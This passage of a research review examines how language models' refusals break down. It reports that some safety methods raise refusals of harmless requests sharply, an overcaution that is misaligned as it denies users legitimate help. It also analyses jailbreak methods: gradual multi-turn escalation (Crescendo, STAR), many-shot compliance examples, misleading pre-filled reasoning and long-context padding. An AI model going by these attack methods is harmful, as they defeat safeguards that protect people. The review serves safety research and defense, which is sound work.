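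On five sets of multi-turn attacks, Llama-3.1 8B gave safe replies 59.9% of the time without the method, 66.3% with the written instructions alone and 90.4% after training. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. On one test of harmless requests, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% in Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% in Qwen. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which understates these increases.

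The trained model diverged from the same model given only instructions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. In a variant trained with a different reward, removing the decision line did more damage than removing the assessment, and on attacks written by people, removing the decision line left the model less safe than the original. The researchers also overwrote the decision at the last turn of 104 attacks. Forcing a decision to refuse made even the untrained model safe every time. Forcing a decision to comply made the untrained model mostly unsafe, but the trained models stayed much safer, so training had changed the answer as well as the decision.

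The protection still depended on position. When the researchers placed the start of a harmful answer *after* a decision to refuse, a few tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama's safety weakened gradually and over more tokens, while the trained Qwen was only slightly safer than its untrained version. The method therefore moves the vulnerable point from the opening phrase to an explicit decision.

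### Where reasoning models lose a refusal

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the decision to refuse can form or change at many more points. Yamaguchi and colleagues located the decision by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and letting the model finish ten times from there. They chose 32 requests whose outcome varied between chains of thought. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on another model's outputs, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. For one request, an opening that described somebody asking the model a question led to refusal in all 15 runs, while a similar opening that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to almost full compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policy, the decision formed gradually. This suggests that a model can learn to use more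 of its reasoning when deciding whether to refuse, but with only two models to compare, other differences in their training could be the cause.

A model can also lose a refusal at the very end of its reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to predict refusal from activations and tracked its score through the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the score rose, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and lead into the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop.

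The plateau may not reflect an intention to refuse. The classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect harmful topics. The intervention is stronger evidence, because switching off the 3% of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that most suppressed refusal brought harmful answers below 10%. Yin and colleagues also repaired two models with little data, fine-tuning them on the 700 examples, out of 40,000, with the largest drops. Harmful answers to direct requests fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other, close to the 2.5% and 1.0% achieved with the full set.

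Recovery examples also work inside the chain of thought. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing how much a bad start matters. When DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model was given the first 200 words of reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the least safe in the same family, its share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from a different family, fell from 95% to 77%. A better start raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 36% to 64%.

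The proposed remedy, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning on a mix of normal prompts and prompts with misleading pre-filled reasoning. Harmful requests come with unsafe reasoning and harmless ones with overcautious reasoning, so the model has to correct the reasoning in both cases to earn the reward. In two distilled models, RECAP improved safety scores by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks compared with standard reinforcement learning. Helpfulness on requests that models tend to refuse wrongly rose by 7.8%. The jailbreak tests had no pre-filled reasoning, so training the model to correct misleading reasoning also improved refusal when it began its reasoning normally.

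## Does refusal weaken as a conversation goes on?

Refusal often weakens when an attacker steers the conversation towards something harmful, but the number of turns seems to explain little of the effect. The content of the earlier turns, the wording of the last request and the number of attempts the attacker gets all matter much more. Some earlier turns make refusal more likely.

### Gradual escalation

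Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn attack, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with a harmless topic and moves gradually towards a harmful one, building each message on the model's last reply. Writing the messages by hand, the researchers obtained most of the 15 forbidden outputs they sought from every model they tried, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3. They also built a tool that uses GPT-4 to write each new message in response to the target's last reply.

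*Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) reports that the tool's average success rate on 50 harmful requests was 56.2% against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. The tool succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 requests against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro.

Russinovich and Salem also describe a small experiment on Llama-2 70B that comes close to a matched design. They tried to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word, a fairly mild goal, by asking two preparatory questions before the final request. The model complied 99.9% of the time with both questions, but only 17.3% of the time without the first, although the final message was identical. When they kept both questions but named the word in the final message instead of referring back to it, compliance fell below 1%.

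The history and the wording each had a large effect. The result with the reworded message is the most informative about generalisation, because the model still refused at the third turn, after the same two questions that had made the indirect wording succeed almost every time. The model could still refuse late in the conversation, but it didn't do so when the follow-up never mentioned the offending word. Earlier refusals may also have contributed to the drop to 17.3%. Without the first question, the model answered the second only 36.2% of the time, so in many of those runs the final message probably came after a refusal.

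### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model may comply with Crescendo because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still fails to refuse. To investigate which, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined the activations of Llama-3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers. This method fine-tunes a model so that harmful text produces very different activations from before, which disrupts the harmful answer. Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, yet 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on the hardened model succeeded. Each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times after refusals, so the two figures don't reflect equal effort.

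For their main analysis, Bullwinkel and colleagues took five manually written conversations that had succeeded in eliciting a harmful reply. They kept that final reply fixed and varied how many of the earlier turns came before it. A classifier then used the model's activations to label each token of the reply as harmful or harmless. The classifier was trained on single-turn examples, where it was more than 99% accurate. As the researchers added earlier turns, it labelled fewer of the same tokens as harmful, and the biggest drop usually came with the first added exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the activations moved back towards the harmful region.

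They also pasted the whole conversation into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked, so the boundaries between turns and the tags marking which text the model had written made almost no difference. Of the six components of dialogue state, preceding context seems to be responsible, not turn position or role. One could even call this a failure of content, because the merged message arrives in the first turn, from the user, where safety training should be strongest. But the evidence comes from five conversations and one small model family.

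Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no prompt in the conversation is explicitly harmful, so the model's activations stay in the harmless region and it keeps complying. On this account, the model fails to recognise the harm. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model can recognise harm and still comply. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the template tokens that follow. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the template tokens, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so accepted harmful requests grouped with the harmless ones.

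This gives two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and adding either to the activations can make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at no. Refusal steering could therefore push the model towards refusing without changing its judgment of the request. Some single-turn jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

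Whether the refusal signal, the harmfulness signal or both fail depends on the attack. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B just before the reply. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. With the persona and the rewording, the harmfulness signal was strong while the model wrote its answer, but this was too late to stop it.

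Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together on harmful requests. In Llama, average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. The code attack, which had produced little harmfulness signal before this training, fell only from 35% to 29%. This suggests that the other attacks succeed largely because the harmfulness signal doesn't lead to refusal. The researchers did not analyse activations during gradual escalation.

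*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* tests Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Based on activations at the end of the user's message, harmful conversations became *easier* to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on. The direction separating harmful from harmless conversations was only weakly aligned with the direction separating successful attacks from failed ones, which was used as a stand-in for refusal. This suggests that the models detect the harm but fail to refuse.

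This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, but they applied a classifier trained on single turns to the reply, whereas the later study read the user's message and computed its best-performing directions from multi-turn conversations. The most likely explanation seems to be that the harmfulness signal changes form as context builds up, so a single-turn classifier misses it even though it is still there. This is far from certain, because later messages in an attack also tend to be more explicit, which would make them easier to classify anyway. All of the multi-turn evidence is also correlational. A better test would repeat Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment in the middle of a Crescendo conversation.

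### Testing the claim that history is the cause

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that dialogue state affects refusal. They argue that each exchange shifts the model's internal state, and that enough exchanges move it across the boundary between refusing and complying. Their procedure, STAR, first rewrites a harmful request in softer language and sets up a professional persona with a legitimate-sounding purpose. A second model then sends up to seven messages, using a judge's score of each reply to choose the next message. The model being tested fails on a request if any of its replies gets the judge's worst score.

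The table compares the reported failure rates for STAR, Crescendo and the most successful of three single-turn attacks, which hides the request in code.

| Model | Single-turn code attack | Crescendo | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 46.0% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 46.0% | 60.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 66.0% | 62.0% | 85.5% |

STAR also reached 96.1% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates are high, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. But the single-turn attack did better than Crescendo on two of the four models, and another multi-turn method in the same comparison never exceeded 25.5%. Spreading an attack over several turns is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a high failure rate.

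Li and colleagues tested whether the conversation history causes compliance by keeping the final query fixed and editing what came before it. They shuffled the earlier scenes, cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its length, kept only the last one or two, or inserted a refusal. All the edits reduced compliance. An inserted refusal reduced it most when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening scene.

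Conversation history clearly has some causal effect, but the shuffling and cutting experiments are hard to interpret. Scrambling or shortening the story gives the model less usable material, which can make its answer less complete and lower the judge's score even if the model is just as willing to help. Running the same edits on a harmless task would show how much the lost material lowers the score. The inserted refusal is better evidence because it adds a short message and leaves the rest of the story in place.

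Li and colleagues also removed parts of STAR one at a time, testing Llama-3 8B on 100 requests. With the full procedure, the model failed on 94% of them. Removing the dialogue history lowered the failure rate most, by 25.5% according to the text, although the accompanying figure shows this as a change in the failure rate, which suggests percentage points. Either way, the model still failed on close to 70% of the requests, so nearly three quarters of the failures did not need any history. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the collapse "fundamentally relies on" conditioning that builds up across turns.

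Without history, every message is an opening message, but the attacker still has the softened wording, the persona and several tries. Seven independent tries, each with a 15% chance of success, would be enough to produce a 67.9% failure rate. But the parts of STAR may compensate for each other, so removing history alone may understate its contribution to the full procedure.

The activations show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues measured how strongly activations in the final layer of Llama-3 8B pointed along the refusal direction. The value was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of STAR, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. About 94% of the fall came with the first turn, which introduced the persona and the softer wording when there was hardly any conversation yet. Li and colleagues describe this as a sudden jump caused by the set-up, followed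 by small steps. It looks much more like an effect of surface content than a gradual loss of refusal.

STAR also replaces each refusal in the conversation history with a harmless stand-in reply. Crescendo's automated version deletes refused turns and tries again. Both methods' failure rates therefore describe conversations with the refusals removed, and Li and colleagues' own test shows that refusals left in the history make later compliance less likely.

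### More turns also mean more attempts

Multi-turn attacks may also succeed partly because they get extra attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that separates the components of multi-turn attacks, points out that one method may beat another because it has better prompts, a better strategy for choosing the next move or a larger search budget.

*AutoAdv* (2025) shows how much this could matter. It reports a success rate of 35% for single-turn attacks and 86% for attacks of up to five turns, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and the erosion of the model's defences. Five *independent* attempts at 35% each would succeed

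$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 88\%$$

of the time. The whole increase could therefore come from having five attempts. In practice some requests are harder than others, so repeated attempts would probably succeed less often than this formula predicts, and the conversation may have contributed something after all. The comparison can't show whether it did.

Crescendo's average success rate on GPT-4 is 56.2%, but it rises to 98% when one success across repeated runs is enough. The rate for PAIR, a single-turn attack that keeps rewriting its message, rises similarly from 40% to 76%. Crescendo still has the higher average, so repetition does not explain all of its advantage.

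*MultiBreak* (2026), another benchmark, allows one attempt per request and finds that multi-turn conversations expose more failures than single-turn prompts with the same harmful aim. This is evidence that repeated attempts alone don't explain the difference. However, a separate attack model wrote the single-turn prompts, so the wording differed as well as the number of turns.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. Scoring each reply separately controls for this, because if attempts were independent, the failure rate would be the same at turn fifty as at turn one. Salmani and Lewis (2026) did this for three open models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and a safety classifier labelled each reply. The study used only two goals, one about specialised medical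 advice and one about building a weapon. The table gives the share of safe replies for each goal, medical advice first.

| Model | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 90%, 100% | 46%, 55% | 28%, 38% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 100%, 100% | 43%, 61% | 22%, 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85%, 100% | 38%, 52% | 15%, 36% |

Repetition alone cannot produce this pattern. Most of the decline also came early, with the safe share falling by 39 to 57 points over the first five further replies and by only another 16 to 23 over the next 45.

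A model does not have to become weaker with every turn for such a curve to appear. Suppose that a model which has just refused gives in at the next turn with probability $a$, and a model which has just given in goes back to refusing with probability $b$. If $q_n$ is the share of safe replies at turn $n$, then

$$q_{n+1} = (1-a)\,q_n + b\,(1-q_n).$$

With invented values of $a = 14\%$ and $b = 9\%$, the safe share falls from 100% at the first reply to 56% at the sixth and settles at 39%. These figures are close to gpt-oss-20b's results on the weapon goal, even though turn number has no effect on either probability. A language model's tendency to continue as it has begun is enough to produce this pattern. The real decline continued late in the conversations, which this simple model does not predict, so something else probably contributed too.

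Salmani and Lewis do not claim that conversation length causes the decline, since the number of turns, the user's persistence and the model's earlier replies all changed together. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer while the replies got worse, so more openly harmful messages don't explain the decline. But a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful goal. The study also relied on one automated judge, and the surrounding conversation may have influenced its labels.

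### Earlier turns that make refusal more likely

The cleanest comparison keeps the last message identical, leaves the model's own replies in place and allows one attempt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports this comparison for nine commercial models, tested in August 2026. Door-in-the-face is a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then retreats to a smaller one. Each of the 60 test questions asked for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Jordan asked each question directly, after a harmless factual question on the same subject, after a refused larger version of the question, and after a refused request on another subject. Two judge models scored the final reply without seeing the earlier turns, so the history could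 not influence their scoring.

The table gives the share of final requests that four of the models answered.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

After answering a harmless question, all nine models complied less with the next request. Compliance fell by 3.7 to 34.5 points, and by 17.8 on average. It should have risen if refusal weakened simply because a conversation had begun. Refusing an earlier request had opposite effects in different model families. After the model refused a larger version of the question, compliance rose by 36.5 points in Opus 5 and fell by 23.0 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when the refused request was unrelated, compliance rose by 16.8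 points in Opus 5, while it fell significantly in five other models.

These results count against the idea that refusal weakens with each turn, and also against the idea that dialogue state has no effect on it. One earlier exchange could raise or lower compliance with an identically worded request by more than 30 points. Every final request came at the second turn, so turn position can't explain the differences between the histories.

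However, the questions are not dangerous, and models mostly declined them because any answer would be a guess. Jordan also tested six of the models on requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, excluding clearly harmful ones. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Asking a harmless question first made little difference here, so the 17.8-point drop is probably specific to the opinion questions. An unrelated refusal earlier in the conversation lowered compliance by roughly 6 to 28 points in the five models with enough requests to judge, including Opus 5. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results from inserting refusals, and suggests that for such requests a refusal in the history usually makes another more likely.

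One harmless opening question reduced compliance in Jordan's experiment but raised it from 17.3% to 99.9% in Russinovich and Salem's Crescendo experiment. The models are several generations apart, which may be enough to explain the difference. Another plausible reason is that Jordan's final request stands on its own, whereas the final message in the Crescendo experiment continues something the model has already written. A harmless turn may help an attacker only when the next message can build on it.

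Earlier comparisons with fixed content also give mixed results on the direction of the effect. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, found that models can respond differently to the same content depending on whether it is sent as one message or several, and that protection against one form does not guarantee protection against the other. The *Automating Deception* results were similarly mixed, as conversation history helped the attacker against GPT-4o but not against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

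### Does safety training reach the later turns?

Retraining a model gives better evidence of what kind of rule it has learned than editing its conversation history does. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares versions of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with different safety training. The Automated Crescendo attack got harmful responses 52.5% of the time from the original models, 32.5% and 22.5% after two existing kinds of safety training, and 15% after the paper's own method. The models trained with the paper's method tended to refuse when the conversation started to turn towards harm, before the final request.

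The paper presents this as a test of whether its training generalises to multi-turn attacks. If the training examples contained no such attacks, a rule tied strictly to the first turn would not have produced the improvement. The test may have used as few as 40 conversations, since all four rates are multiples of 2.5%. Circuit breakers are a counterexample, because more than half of the Crescendo attacks still got through, even though the training also taught a model to block harmful content and worked well against unfamiliar single-turn attacks. Whether safety training still works later in a conversation therefore seems to depend on what it teaches the model to respond to. Training a model to notice where a conversation is heading has a better chance of working at turn six than training it to react to an openly harmful request.

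## What do many examples or a long context do to refusal?

Filling the context with examples of an assistant complying can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Context length has a much less consistent effect, and long filler text has made some models refuse less and others refuse more.

### Examples of an assistant complying

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word without being told to. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability. The attacker fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. Because the assistant complied in every earlier exchange, the model is more likely to continue the pattern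 and comply again.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 reliably produced insults and violent or deceitful content. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful answers. The researchers sent each invented dialogue and the real request together in a single message, so the request always came in the first turn. Of the six components of dialogue state, mainly the preceding context changed.

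The examples had to be varied, but they did not have to match the topic of the request. Examples about discrimination alone did not get the model to answer requests for deception, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as deception examples did. Varied examples seem to give the model evidence that the assistant answers everything, while a narrow set does not.

Changing the role labels in the invented dialogue, for instance by swapping user and assistant, appeared to make the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues suggest that the altered prompts may be further from the safety training data, which the state-bound hypothesis would predict. However, they tested the label changes only on attempts to get the model to insult the user.

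### Why more training delays the failure

Anil and colleagues measured the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply after $n$ examples. A lower value of this loss means that the reply is more likely. It followed a power law:

$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

Here $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples lower it, and $K$ is the floor that the loss approaches. In-context learning of harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so they had larger exponents.

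Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly raised $C$, without reducing $\alpha$ or significantly changing $K$. The table shows why this matters, using invented values with $K = 0$.

| Examples | Loss with C = 4, α = 0.5 | Loss with C = 8, α = 0.5 | Loss with C = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

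A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. The original model reaches this loss after 16 examples. Doubling $C$ raises that number to 64, because the number of examples needed to reach a loss of $L$ is $(C/L)^{1/\alpha}$. The added protection shrinks as examples accumulate, since doubling $C$ adds 4 to the loss at one example but only 0.25 at 256. Halving $\alpha$ would have had no effect at one example but a much larger effect at 256. Raising $K$ to 3 would have capped the typical probability at about 5%, however long the prompt.

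Training that only raises $C$ therefore delays the failure without preventing it. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the delay might be enough in a model with a short context window (the maximum length of its input). But they also found that adding another jailbreak technique to the examples reduced the number needed.

This measure tracks the probability of specific harmful replies, so it can miss a model that gives those exact words a low probability but still complies in its own words. However, it can detect a growing risk long before any sampled reply is harmful.

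The researchers then trained directly on the attack, fine-tuning a model to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples and testing it with up to 30. Again $C$ rose and $\alpha$ barely changed, and reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model had the same result. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that such fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". Training on part of the range of context lengths had helped, but additional examples kept eroding refusal at about the same rate.

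Changing the prompt worked better. With 205 examples in the context, placing a warning before and after the prompt cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding demonstrations of refusal cut it only to 54%. The model could evidently still refuse after 205 examples of compliance, much as inserting an assistant header can bring back a refusal in the middle of a harmful reply. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning also made the model refuse harmless requests.

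### Examples as evidence

One explanation of these curves treats each example as evidence about what kind of assistant the model is supposed to continue. Suppose it considers only two, one that complies with everything and one that refuses harmful requests. If each example is $\lambda$ times as likely to come from the compliant assistant, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{compliant} \mid n)}{P(\text{refusing} \mid n)} = \log \frac{P(\text{compliant})}{P(\text{refusing})} + n \log \lambda.$$

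The first term on the right is the prior, the model's expectation before it reads any examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds of the compliant assistant are 1 to 100 and that $\lambda = 2$. Each example then doubles the odds, so seven examples make the compliant assistant the more likely of the two. If safety training cuts the prior odds a hundredfold, to 1 to 10,000, it takes only seven more examples, or 14 in total.

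In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a more general version of this rule and fitted it to small models trained from scratch and to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which includes its safety training. Tuning lowered the model's prior probability that harmful behaviour was the task, but enough examples still raised that probability to nearly 1.

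Arora and colleagues' rule fitted the seven models about as well as a power law did, with an average error of 0.163 against the power law's 0.168. The fit therefore doesn't establish that language models are Bayesian, and they don't claim that it does. It also doesn't show that training can change only the prior. In their small models, light fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, but heavier fine-tuning also damaged the model's knowledge of the suppressed tasks. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to cause that damage.

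In real models the evidence accumulates more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, replaced $n$ with a smaller power of itself and added a term for steering the model's activations:

$$\log \text{odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma\,n^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $b$ is the prior log odds, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each behaviour. They replicated the many-shot curves on Llama-3.1 8B with up to 128 examples, using yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then flipped over a fairly narrow range of $n$. Steering changed how many examples the flip took, and the formula's predictions of that number correlated at 0.97 with the observed values. They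 also tested Qwen-2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B.

An abrupt flip is a problem for evaluators because a model that behaves well after ten examples may stop behaving well after only a few more. However, these questions were about personality, and agreeing with a callous statement is a much milder failure than answering a dangerous request.

The Bayesian account also revises the state-bound rule, in which the reach of safety training, $w(s)$, drops from 1 to 0 outside the training states. If examples act as evidence, $w(s)$ instead falls as evidence of compliance builds up in the context. A refusal in the context should then raise $w(s)$, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that refusals inserted into a conversation reduced later compliance.

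### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

Anil and colleagues' pessimistic result did not hold in a later experiment. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks that ended in a proper reply, either a refusal or an answer without insults. Half of these attacks used the model's real role tags and half used invented ones. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

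On insults, the slope of the loss on logarithmic axes went from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer made an insult more likely. The slope also became flat or slightly positive on two sets of harmful questions not used in training. On the set used in training, the slope became shallower but stayed negative, at −0.011.

The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 judged appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 48 examples (28 in the last row).

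| Type of attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insults, used in training | 3% | 97% |
| Harmful questions, used in training | 54% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, new set A | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, new set B | 78% | 96% |

The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. It also did as well as the original model on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. The main drawback was in long harmless conversations, where judges preferred the original model's style.

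Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented role tags for the difference from the earlier study. They report that without the tags, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. That would be encouraging, because it would mean that varying one part of the dialogue state helped the model learn a broader rule. But their training attacks also contained 8 to 65 examples, compared with at most ten in the earlier study, and they used a different model.

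Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, well outside the trained range. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on up to 48, within their own trained range, so a model that had learned to resist attacks only at the lengths used in training could have produced their flat curves. They project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on one set of harmful questions at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treated 8,192 tokens as the model's limit, but other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so this projection should be testable.

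### Is it the length or the content?

Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, and length could weaken refusal whatever the text contains. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and filled contexts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges. Attack success followed the number of tokens much more closely than the number of exchanges.

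Kim and colleagues then changed the text used to fill the context. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers overcame refusal as well as harmful ones did, or better. Repeating a single exchange also worked, as did meaningless placeholder text. They conclude that context length is the main cause and that the content of the examples hardly matters.

That conclusion is too strong, because nearly all of these experiments kept a malicious role-play instruction at the top of the prompt. With a harmless instruction there instead, the models mostly resisted, and attack success rose mainly near the maximum length. Even with the malicious instruction, success did not increase steadily. It peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit, so a longer context made the models safer over much of the range. The results show only that long filler can help an existing jailbreak.

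Before instruction tuning, harmful examples made Llama-3.1 8B more likely to comply and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning would predict. Instruction tuning reversed this pattern. Kim and colleagues call for more research into the reversal, but note that Meta reported using fine-tuning to improve Llama 3.1's defence against many-shot jailbreaking, which may help explain it. If that training contained only harmful examples, the model may have learned to refuse more often after them, but not after long stretches of harmless text. This would be a clear case of training that protects only the states it covers, but it is a guess, since nobody has published the training data.

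More recent evidence suggests that how a context presents harmful text can greatly affect a model's answers, even when the context's length barely changes. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. They presented the advice as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, then asked 64 questions, most of them about other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as an assistant's answers than when it appeared as documents, where the share stayed below 1%.

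An explicit request to continue in the style of the financial documents raised their figure from 0% to 68%. A control using harmless documents of matched length showed that the harmful content was also necessary, so length can't explain these results. The model has to read harmful text *and* treat it as behaviour to continue, which supports the account of many-shot jailbreaking as in-context learning. However, several other frontier and open models showed no gap between the two presentations, and Liu and colleagues measured bad answers to harmless questions rather than refusals of harmful ones.

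Some models refuse reliably in a long context when the harm is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both handled every explicit harmful request safely when they had to retrieve it from a long text, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts on a separate test, compared with 1.6% for the original model, which makes their perfect scores less impressive.

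### Padding an agent's context

Agents build up long contexts as they work, so Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied how padding affects them in *When Refusals Fail*. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several tool calls, together with harmless versions of the tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after each task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. The instructions named the first tool to use and spelled out the steps, so that planning ability would matter less.

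The table shows what happened as random padding after the task grew longer.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fairly stable, with a jump near its length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

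The study gives inconsistent figures for Grok 4 Fast. In the abstract, the model's refusal rate falls to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but in the results section it falls by half, which would be to about 40%. Either figure is a substantial drop.

As the context grew, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok refused less often, which counts against any general rule that long contexts weaken refusal. This is weak evidence about safety training, though, because both models also lost much of their ability to do harmless tasks. Grok completed almost no tasks at 200,000 tokens, so it did not carry out the harmful tasks it failed to refuse. A model that can no longer follow its instructions may also be unable to detect which requests it should refuse.

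GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third, while its score on harmless ones halved. Lost ability and added refusals could together explain this drop. The share of harmful tasks it did *not* refuse went from about 95% to 60%, and multiplying that reduction by the halved ability gives

$$0.5 \times \frac{0.60}{0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

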